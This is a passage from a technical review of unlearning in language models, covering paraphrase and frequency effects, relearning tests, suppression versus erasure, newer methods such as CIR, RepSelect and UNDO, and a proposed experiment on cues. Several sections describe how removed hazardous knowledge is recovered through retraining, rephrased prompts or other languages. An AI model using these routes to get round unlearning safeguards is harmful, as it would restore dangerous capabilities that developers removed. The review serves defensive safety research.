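With ordinary paragraphs, the models lost the facts they were meant to keep as fast as the ones they were meant to forget. These models had learned the facts about as well as the models that saw one wording, so poor learning can't explain the loss. Removing everything about a person helped somewhat, because no paragraph then mixed facts to keep with facts to remove. Giving each fact its own sentence helped more, even though the sentences still shared a paragraph.

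The improvement in the last result may also come partly from a similarity in form. The unlearning text for the families also consisted of single-fact sentences, so the separated paragraphs resembled it more closely than the ordinary paragraphs did.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers write training data so that facts likely to be removed later are kept separate. They anticipate the objection that a developer who knows what to remove could leave it out, and reply that many removal requests come after training, for example from a celebrity who wants family details deleted. The objection is stronger for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who can identify the hazardous sentences well enough to separate them can usually filter them out.

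### Facts that appear more often than others

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, along with questions about half of the people. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, unlike a setup that teaches every fact in three wordings. Each repeat used a newly drawn sentence template, so the frequent facts also appeared in more wordings.

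The researchers then unlearned facts using only questions and answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for frequent and rare biographies alike. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent ones. Before unlearning, it had completed nearly all the biographies correctly, with no visible advantage for the frequent ones. The same pattern held in models up to ten times larger, which also retained more of the biographical information while failing the questions. Refusal training was an exception because it left biography completion above 98% for both groups.

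Krishnan and colleagues found a similar trend in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in that data, then tried to unlearn common and rare pairs. For the same loss of general ability, common pairs were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped producing a common answer, its score on a true-or-false version of the question stayed at 99% or more. Common pairs probably also have more related facts from which a model could deduce them, so frequency may not be the only cause. The invented biographies are better evidence on whether frequency itself matters. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) reports that in code models, too, the number of duplicates of a sensitive item significantly affects how useful the model remains after unlearning.

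These findings seem to contradict the paraphrase experiment, but the two designs differ in how much exposure the other facts had. Wu and colleagues used three wordings for the facts to be kept as well as for the targets, so their score compares each target with facts that had equal exposure. In the GPT-2 experiment, the frequent targets had ten times the exposure of the facts around them. A fact may therefore resist removal because the model learned it better than the surrounding facts, rather than because the model read it many times. The GPT-2 experiment also tested facts in a different form from the one used to unlearn them, whereas the family experiment used statements throughout.

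The number of times a fact appears in the training data isn't enough to predict how hard it will be to remove. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) worked with TOFU, where the model presumably sees every fact about equally often. Before any unlearning, they compared the circuit behind each answer with circuits for examples known to be easy or hard to unlearn. With forget sets whose circuits resembled those of the hard examples, the average unlearning score fell from 57.8 to 43.7 out of 100. The hard facts relied on longer pathways, closer to the model's output, but this correlation doesn't establish that the long pathways caused the resistance.

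### Forgetting the form instead of the fact

The surviving biographies suggest that a model can lose the ability to answer a kind of question without losing the information. Ye and colleagues used refusal training to make Llama3-8B forget famous people, and it forgot them on plain questions but barely at all on multiple choice. For people the model was supposed to remember, the probability of the correct answer also fell, by 48% on plain questions but only 5% on multiple choice. The model had largely learned to avoid the plain-question format, whoever the question was about.

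Rewording a question is not always enough to expose the problem. *OFMU* (2025) tested unlearning on TOFU with paraphrased questions, questions that need two or three steps, and questions in another language. Negative preference optimization and its simplified variant were less effective on the multi-step questions and those in another language.

One result suggests that unlearning does not depend strongly on the exact form of the text in the forget set. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the biology papers in the WMDP forget set before applying RMU to Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9% to 31.4% with the rewritten papers and to 32.3% with the originals. The two unlearned models' errors overlapped by more than 93%. Masking 30% of the words made little difference, and using only the key biological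 terms worked about as well as using the full text.

So RMU apparently doesn't depend on the exact sentences in the forget set, though the rewritten papers kept 94.5% of the key terms. This result fits the earlier finding that hazard-related words can disrupt an RMU model's answer to a harmless question. If RMU works largely by reacting to vocabulary, rewording the forget set won't weaken it, but a prompt that describes the same thing in everyday words might avoid its effect. The experiment used the same test questions each time and didn't include such prompts.

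In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how form matters. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten of the TOFU authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name given a birthplace and birth date. They then trained the unlearned model further on one of two harmless sets: other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or full-name questions about different authors, which shared the test's sentence pattern but none of the people.

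Training on text that shared a pattern with the forgotten names restored them better than training on text about the same people. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back after a few updates. Further training on the same authors never did, even though that text contained the names. A model can't learn an invented person's name from a list of other people's names, so the forgotten names must still have been in the weights.

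Yoon and colleagues traced this to the repeated wording of the answers, which all opened with something like "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. As unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the repeated opening than on the names. Training on any text with the same opening restored the model's ability to produce the opening, and it then recovered the names too.

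To fix this, they paraphrased the questions in the forget set into many different structures. The loss on the openings and the names then rose about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back in the same test. The model also did better on facts about authors it was meant to remember, with an average score across three measures of 0.31, compared with 0.16 when the original forget set was used. But both models still did poorly on those facts, giving the correct answer a probability of only 0.06 with varied questions and 0.004 without. A developer would want to see the same benefit with a less damaging unlearning method before relying on paraphrasing.

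### One encoding or several

These results are consistent with two ways a model could store a fact that appeared in its training data in many wordings. The model may have one shared encoding that all the wordings activate, or several separate encodings, each activated by some of the wordings.

If all wordings of a fact share one encoding, a removal that damages it should work for every wording, including ones the developer never tried, and extra wordings in training should not make removal much harder. If the wordings have separate encodings, a removal fitted to one should leave the fact accessible through the others. The developer would then have to cover more wordings for facts learned in more wordings, and would probably cause more collateral damage.

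The main evidence for separate encodings comes from *Knowledge Localization* by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), who looked for the neurons most responsible for each answer. For 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, they found largely different neurons when the question was phrased differently. For these facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing scored only 0.04 out of 1 on other phrasings, compared with 0.30 for facts whose neurons were more consistent. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) similarly reports that separate groups of neurons could each express the same fact. These are early studies, and their methods for finding neurons are crude. In LLaMA3-8B, erasure scored only 0.34 even on the phrasing used to find the neurons, so those neurons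 can't have held all of the fact.

More recent evidence favors sharing, at least for the identity of a well-known person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity. The neuron for Barack Obama was mostly the same when they misspelled or rephrased the name, and they saw similar stability for acronyms and names in other languages. Reversing and amplifying a neuron's signal selectively impaired recall for 131 of 200 entities. For Obama, recall fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. The effect was weaker in the other six models, and reversing a signal is a stronger intervention than deleting it. The neuron also gives access to everything the model knows about Obama, so it is a poor target for removing a single fact.

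The paraphrase experiment also supports a shared encoding. Unlearning from three new wordings instead of one helped about equally whether the model had learned each fact in three wordings or one. With task vectors, the average normalized score rose by 0.05 in both cases. With gradient ascent, it rose by 0.01 for models that had learned three wordings and by 0.02 for those that had learned one. If the wordings were encoded separately, the gains should have been larger for models that had learned three.

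A shared encoding can produce form-dependent forgetting, so such forgetting doesn't prove that the encodings are separate. Unlearning may stop one kind of question from retrieving the fact without removing the fact itself. The returning author names fit this explanation well, since training on an opening phrase wouldn't recreate a deleted name. Premise 3 would then hold even with a single encoding, because the developer would have blocked only one route to it.

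Wu and colleagues didn't retrain their unlearned models to see whether the facts returned, so their better scores could mean that the methods blocked routes to the encoding more thoroughly without damaging it. Their models had also learned the facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, and a fact that appears thousands of times in pretraining, among many related facts, may be stored differently. Wu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to pretraining but leave testing this to future work.

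## What relearning after unlearning shows

Researchers can test whether unlearning removed a fact or only blocked access to it by training the model further and checking whether the fact comes back, which is called relearning. If they train on the removed facts, recovering those facts is weak evidence, since a model can also learn facts it never knew. But suppose a developer applies unlearning to the dates of 1,000 unrelated events, retrains the model on 800 of them, and finds that it also gives the right dates for the other 200. The model couldn't have worked out those 200 dates from the 800, so they were probably still in the weights.

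### The held-out-fact test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a test. They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has removed that fact, the treated weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

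$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to estimate whether any information was left. They worked with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions without the ones that overlapped. They divided each set into five parts, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They measured

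$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three sets when unlearning had left the model with at least 95% of its accuracy on other material. Lucky guesses inflate this rate. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%. Corrected for guessing, that score means the unlearned model has about 80% of the original's knowledge.

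Two controls make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger generated random birthdays for invented people and trained a model on four-fifths of them, all new to it. On the remaining fifth, its best score across many runs was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birthdays doesn't teach a model the others. They also deliberately hid facts in a model by training only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then unlearning them by changing only the second half. The facts must still have been in the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

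When Llama 3 learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then underwent ordinary unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing would give a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scored 80%, so this is close to no recovery. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, although this comparison rests on a single fine-tuned dataset. This possible difference is another reason for caution about the paraphrase experiments, which also relied on fine-tuning.

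These results are now two years old. The test is still in use, but newer methods have replaced the ones Deeb and Roger tested, and several of them do much better on it.

### Why facts come back together

Retraining on one fact can restore an unrelated one if the same mechanism was suppressing both. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such suppression inside unlearned models. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the removed answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the effect of a small change in that activity. If unlearning had erased a fact, the neurons that raised the answer's probability should have lost influence. In most of the models they examined, the larger change was that other neurons had started to lower that probability.

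Yang and colleagues then unlearned facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B and retrained the model on a tenth of them. Accuracy on the remaining forgotten facts rose from 0% to 68% in the model treated with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO. When they added a penalty that kept opposing neurons from growing stronger during unlearning, accuracy rose only to 15%.

The lower of these scores are hard to interpret. The researchers took 33% as random accuracy when deciding when to stop unlearning, so a model that rises from 0% to 15% or 18% may only have gone back to guessing. Their finding that retraining Llama on unrelated instructions revived forgotten facts is hard to interpret for the same reason, because none of those scores was above about 33%. The results for gradient ascent and RMU are well above 33%, so guessing can't explain them.

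Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tested the idea of shared suppression by trying to prevent the sharing. They divided the forget set into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. If each stage creates its own inhibitor, retraining on B should remove the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one that covers only A.

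This is roughly what happened when the researchers applied the layered version of RMU to Zephyr-7B. Retraining on B brought back C but not A. However, the facts in A that did not return may still have been in the weights, suppressed by a separate inhibitor. When the researchers changed the form of the retraining material, accuracy on the earlier groups rose by a further 10% on average. Deeb and Roger had anticipated this problem, cautioning that their test could miss facts that are suppressed separately. Recovering independent facts is therefore good evidence that they were still stored, but failing to recover them is much weaker evidence that they are gone.

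### Avoiding what harmless text needs

Several researchers have tried to make unlearning last by changing which parts of a model's activity it acts on. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) start by observing that unlearning one fact damages similar ones. By their measure, which compares the weight changes for two facts, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupts the Paris fact itself.

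The reason is that each training update to a layer is the product of the activation entering the layer and an error signal coming back from the output. Suppose the activation is $(10, 1, 0)$ for the sentence about France and $(10, 0, 1)$ for the one about Spain, where the first number stands for everything the sentences share. An update built from the France activation changes the layer's output for each sentence in proportion to the dot product of the France activation with that sentence's activation. This is 101 for France and 100 for Spain. If the developer sets the shared number to zero before building the update, the dot products fall to 1 for France and 0 for Spain, so the update has a weaker effect on France and none on Spain.

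CIR does this with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. It removes the average activation and the leading components from the activations, does the same to the error signals, and builds the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang think unlearned knowledge recovers because ordinary unlearning mostly breaks general concepts, and retraining on any text from the same field, which uses the same concepts, repairs them.

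Some evidence for this account comes from 50 unlearning runs. The researchers recorded how far accuracy had fallen by the time the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning past that point, and then retrained the model. Retraining restored the accuracy lost after that point but not the accuracy lost before it. Since they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, it may not carry over to other models or methods.

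On Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 80 times as much as the best older method did, and on its cybersecurity questions by 30 times as much. These ratios are large mainly because the older methods achieved so little. The test sets were also small. For biology, the researchers retrained on 80% of 112 questions and tested on the rest, about 22, so each question changes accuracy by more than four percentage points.

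Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a mathematical reason why changes to the leading components are easy to reverse. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of activations along component $k$, $T$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a constant, the share of the change that retraining reverses is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a leading component and 0.03 for a minor component with a hundredth of its variance. Retraining then reverses 95% of the change along the leading component and 3% along the minor one. The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear and that the retraining text has the same leading components as the removed text.

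Their method, minor-component unlearning, removes the leading components before calculating the unlearning loss, while CIR removes them from the update that follows, so the two can work together. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. MLP breaking, the loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR, pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original values.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | MMLU | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | MMLU |
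|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking + minor components | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
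| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The combination in the last row kept biology accuracy close to chance even after retraining and lowered MMLU by less than a point. Most of the improvement on biology came from CIR. Minor-component unlearning helped by only one to four points without CIR, and by three to eight points with it. Xiao and colleagues filtered their questions as Sondej and Yang did, so their test sets were probably small too, and the difference between 29.7% and 26.4% could amount to about one question. The cybersecurity result has better support, because removing the same number of random directions left accuracy after retraining at 37.6%, no better than CIR alone.

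Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed CIR's idea further in *RepSelect*. They compared where different methods change the weights. The top 50 components contained 33% to 41% of the change from older methods, 34% of the change from retraining, and about 6% of the change from RepSelect. If older methods and retraining act on the same directions, that would help explain why retraining easily undoes the older methods' changes.

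RepSelect weakens the leading components instead of deleting them. If $a$ is an activation, $v_i$ is the direction of component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ measures its strength, the new activation is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. A component ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its size, and the weakest stays as it was. RepSelect treats the error signals in the same way.

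The researchers tested the method on five datasets and three models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, with the same limit on damage to ordinary text for every method. After retraining, it still lowered the probability of unwanted answers, relative to the untreated model, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did. On biology, retraining roughly doubled the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token of the right answer, but only from 0.017 to 0.033. The method worked less well on unwanted behavior. For replies that condoned cruelty to animals, retraining raised the probability per token from 0.128 to 0.178.

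Sondej and colleagues also tested retraining designed to counter RepSelect, and it recovered less than ordinary retraining. Their results are the best evidence so far that unlearning can survive further training on related material, although they come from fairly small models and lists of a few hundred facts.

### Copying the behavior into a damaged network

Another approach discards the original model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model, judged by its behavior, had lost its Korean.

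When Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model and the reference model on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network that had learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the reference model. All three had nearly the same outputs before this training, so the advantage must have come from the bilingual model's weights. The bilingual model had also read twice as much text as the reference model, which might help it learn any language faster, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues got the same result in a parallel experiment where they gave both models the same number of training steps and replaced one model's multiplication and division exercises with English text.

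Training a fresh network to copy an unlearned model should therefore leave the hidden knowledge behind, but it costs almost as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model, in a method they call UNDO. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the copy starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

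and then learns to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. When $\alpha$ is 0, the copy is the unlearned model itself. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, it is a random network. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, on the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

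The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. A developer with more computing power could check this.

### How much depends on the search

A model can seem to withstand retraining because the tester tried too few training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defenses on the biology questions of WMDP, varying the training settings for each. All ten models passed 60% accuracy in at least one setting. The model defended with TAR was still at 31% after 510 training steps in one setting, but it passed 60% in each of the other four.

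The ten methods did not include CIR, RepSelect, minor-component unlearning or UNDO, so this result doesn't refute them. Lee and colleagues varied the settings and reported the worst case, whereas Sondej and Yang describe a single retraining setup for CIR. An independent test of the newer methods with a similarly wide search would be informative.

One of the ten defenses was the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. It also passed 60%, but only in one setting, where it took about 126 steps while the other nine took 20 to 66. The filtered model had much less to recover, so retraining must largely have taught it the material or improved its guessing. Reaching a target score after training on the removed subject is therefore not evidence that a model had kept the information. The extra steps the filtered model needed are more informative.

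Resistance to retraining doesn't prove that knowledge was removed either. Rosati and colleagues also introduce SpecDef, which rescales parts of a network so that its outputs stay practically the same but further training makes it break down. If a developer applied it to a model that still had all its hazardous knowledge, the model would answer hazardous questions as well as before, yet retraining would fail. Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who understands this kind of defense can undo it with a linear increase in model size. The proof covers methods that slow training down but not methods that remove information, because faster training can't restore the missing information.

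### Recovery or repair

A model can also seem to resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) provide a way to detect this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They estimate how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a given text, then measure how much unlearning alters the pattern of these sensitivities across all the weights. They do this for text about the target, text on neighboring subjects that the model should still know, and general text.

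Each treated model falls into one of four classes. In a *no-op*, almost nothing changes. In a *globally destructive* result, sensitivity to general text changes about as much as sensitivity to the target's field. Otherwise, the result is *partially localized* if the change is larger for the target than for neighboring subjects, and *collateral dominant* if it isn't. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, in percent, and the accuracy each class regained after a fixed amount of retraining, in percentage points.

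| Class and methods | Target | Neighboring | General | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (ATU, RSV, Obliviate) | 0.03–0.08 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.2–0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Partially localized (RMU) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| Collateral dominant (Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO) | 6.1–7.6 | 6.6–17.8 | 0.2–2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Globally destructive (gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA) | 2.8–14.2 | 4.7–14.4 | 11.4–15.3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

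Models at both extremes regained almost no accuracy. The no-op models had never lost any. The globally destructive ones had fallen to about chance on the target questions and lost much of their general ability, and this amount of retraining wasn't enough to repair them. Both would seem more secure than RMU to a developer who looked only at the last column.

The middle classes are less clear-cut. RMU counts as partially localized because 7.1 is more than 6.0, but the margins of error overlap. RMU also falls into different classes on different models, from no-op on Qwen3-32B to collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge is gone.

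Damage also affects how to interpret a successful recovery. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 65% to 30% on both the target questions and an unrelated exam, and retraining then raises both to 50%, the model may have regained only its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

If a model recovers facts that are impossible to guess, such as random birthdays, those facts must still have been in its weights, because repairing its grammar or its grasp of the question format can't supply a date. Damage to those abilities then explains why the model couldn't access the facts, but the removal still failed. If a capable reader can rule out some of the wrong options, as with many WMDP questions, a repaired model may score higher without having stored the answers.

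Both explanations are possible for RMU in the table from Xiao and colleagues. Unlearning biology had lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5%, so some of the 23 points that the model regained on biology may reflect general repair. The models treated with CIR and MLP breaking had hardly any general damage to repair, but guessing may still have contributed to their gains. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the 7 others. With so few questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

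Comparison with a reference model never trained on the target material would separate these explanations. If the same retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 25% to 45% and the reference model's from 25% to 40%, only the five-point difference is evidence of stored knowledge. The other 15 points come from what any model would learn from the retraining, such as the question format, shortcuts and related facts.

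Comparing two models' relearning speeds works only if they have similar accuracy on the target and similar general ability before retraining. A damaged model has more to regain, and one that starts closer to the target score needs less improvement. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model began at 41% and some of the unlearned ones at 20% to 30%, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. Lee and colleagues' language experiment avoids this problem because their models behaved almost identically at the start. Without a comparable reference model, researchers have to rely on the facts being independent and hard to guess.

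### From retraining to prompts

Retraining changes a model's weights, while a prompt changes only its activations. If independent facts return after retraining, they were still stored, so a prompt might also be able to recover them. But the suppression may block every prompt until training weakens it. Retraining can therefore show that the model still holds target information, but it can't establish premise 4 of the argument against a single removal, that the model can use the information other cues carry.

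Deeb and Roger retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the method's developers had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP. But when Diamant and colleagues put solved biology questions in the prompt of a Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, its accuracy stayed near chance. The knowledge was probably still in the model, but those prompts didn't retrieve it. Other prompts may do better, since Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written prompts got hazardous information out of RMU models that had resisted many automated attempts.

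Changing the language of the prompt might also be enough. Sondej and Yang estimate that unlearning the capital of France in English affected the same fact 54% as strongly in German, but only 16% as strongly in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. They predicted these effects from the similarity of weight changes in a one-billion-parameter model and didn't check whether the model would still name Paris in Portuguese.

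In the *RepSelect* study, Sondej and colleagues tested recovery both by retraining the models and by putting five examples from the same dataset in the prompt. With these examples, untreated Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.517 on biology, the version treated with NPO scored 0.511, and the version treated with RepSelect scored 0.001. NPO had barely reduced the model's knowledge under the study's limit on damage, so its score isn't evidence that the prompt restored anything.

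RepSelect's score of 0.001 is also less reassuring than it looks. If these were the benchmark's usual four-option questions, guessing would score about 0.25, so a score this low would mean that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

The researchers tuned each method separately for the two tests, so no single treated model necessarily did well on both. The examples in the prompt were other items from the dataset, not clues to the removed fact. They could help a model answer biology questions, but they couldn't show whether several clues to one removed fact would bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* also combined retraining with information in the prompt, but the abstracts in its prompts more or less stated the answers.

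## How to test removal while varying the number of cues

To test whether several cues would bring back a removed fact, an experimenter has to add them to the prompt one at a time and keep everything else the same. In published tests, the number of cues tends to change along with their strength, their overlap, or their resemblance to the text the developer used to fit the removal.

### What published tests vary

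Zhao and colleagues gave models hints about forgotten algorithms at three levels of detail, but the more detailed hints contained both more clues and stronger ones. Qian and colleagues varied the kind of reasoning that leads to a removed fact, not the number of clues. Wang and colleagues started with the facts that had the most supporting paths, so their larger forget sets had fewer paths per fact, and the effect of set size can't be separated from the effect of path count.

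Diamant and colleagues came closest to varying only the number of cues. In WMDP++, they changed how many solved questions preceded each biology question. The ELM model's accuracy generally rose with more solved questions and dipped slightly at the highest counts. But the solved questions weren't clues to the missing answer, so the rise isn't a sign that the model combined evidence from several cues.

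*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests models with exactly one cue. Each question describes a public figure by one trait instead of a name, and the model has to pick another fact about the same person. The wrong options come from people of the same gender and generation, which rules out some easy guesses. Repeating the question with the name shows whether the model knows the fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.5% from the trait alone for well-known entertainers. For lesser-known ones it scored 61.7%, about 17 points below its score with the name. One cue can therefore be enough for a capable model, as Premise 1 requires, but not for every fact.

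They also applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 69% on questions the model had previously answered perfectly, and to between 74% and 77% on a sanity-check set. For popular figures, the unlearned models named the person targeted for unlearning in their written reasoning in over 74% of cases. This is good evidence of stored knowledge, because the name wasn't in the prompt and a model that had no training data about the person couldn't have supplied it.

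The results for lesser-known figures are harder to interpret. The models never wrote these figures' names but still scored 60% to 90%. A model could score this well by associating traits that often occur together, without identifying the person who has both. Only a test on a model that had never read about these people could show how high a score such associations can produce on their own.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* They taught several vision-language models, which process images as well as text, about 60 invented people. They tested the original, taught and treated versions of each model on 4,860 questions kept out of training. Some questions ask directly about a person, while others require the model to combine clues, such as a photograph and a family relationship. However, the experiment doesn't vary the number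 of clues.

### An experiment with invented facts

To isolate the effect of the number of cues, an experimenter needs facts that the model can learn from only one source, such as harmless invented facts. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose the experimenter invents 800 sculptors and randomly assigns each a studio in Paris, Rome, London or Cairo. Each sculptor also has four personal details that no other sculptor shares. For example, Ilse Marrowby works in Rome, carves only green slate, trained under Tobin Feld, won the Lantern Prize and owns a three-legged cat. The aim is to remove a model's knowledge of the cities where 400 of the sculptors work and keep everything else.

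The same test applies to three versions of one base model. The taught model was trained on every detail and every city. Some training sentences pair the city with the sculptor's name, and others pair it with a single detail, as in "The sculptor who carves green slate works in Rome". The treated model is a copy of the taught model after the removal.

The never-taught model has trained on the same text, except that sentences about the cities of 400 other invented sculptors replace the sentences about the targets' cities. It has learned that Marrowby carves green slate and has had as much training on sentences about sculptors' cities as the taught model, but nothing in its training text implies that she works in Rome.

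The test question is where Marrowby works, with the four cities as answer choices. Four slots precede the question, and each holds either a cue or a neutral sentence, such as one about her shoe size. The neutral sentences keep the prompt's length and layout the same from zero cues to four. A second version of the question leaves out her name, so the model can identify her only from the cues.

The type of cue should vary separately from the number of cues. Marrowby's details are redundant because any one of them identifies her. Another group of sculptors could have details that identify a sculptor only in combination. For example, many of them might carve slate and many might own cats, but only one does both. A third type is ordinary evidence about the city, such as a remark that the studio is unbearably hot in July, which favors Cairo and Rome. Only this third type should help the never-taught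 model.

The experimenter can also vary the strength of the cues while keeping their number fixed, or vary their number while keeping their combined strength fixed. In the earlier example with two cities, three independent hints, each right 70% of the time, gave an accuracy of 78.4%. A single hint that is right 78.4% of the time is equally strong. If the treated model recovers more from the three weak hints than from the single strong one, the number of cues matters beyond the total evidence they provide. The experimenter should use the never-taught model to check that the hints are as reliable and independent as intended.

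Varying only the number of cues can obscure which ones matter. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model growing portions of a worked solution, and for 68% to 75% of problems, success didn't rise steadily as the portion grew. Particular steps mattered more than the amount shown. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the input from a system that translates American Sign Language. Hiding the hands clearly hurt its performance, but hiding the face or body often didn't.

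Four cues can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the experimenter should test all of them. One combination has no cues, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. With 400 target sculptors, this comes to 6,400 prompts per model for each type of cue, which takes little compute. Every sculptor appears in every combination, so a difference in results between one cue and three can't come from easier facts. Controlling for difficulty matters because in the hint study, models without hints recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings and none of the six with high ones.

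### Cues that the removal has not seen

Premise 2 is about the text the developer uses to fit the removal, so the experimenter should fit each removal method on several sets of prompts. In one set, each prompt could mention only the sculptor's material or only her teacher. In another, each prompt could mention her material, teacher and prize together. A third set could use every cue, alone and in every combination. All three sets should have the same number of examples, since otherwise a removal fitted on a wider range of cues might work better just because it had more data.

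If a removal is fitted on prompts that contain both cues, the test must include prompts with each cue alone, since the removal can work on the pair and fail on either cue alone, as in the earlier example with a river and a landmark. The experimenter should also rotate which details are used to fit the removal. If the cat is always held out, a high score on prompts about cats might only mean that cats are easy for models to recall.

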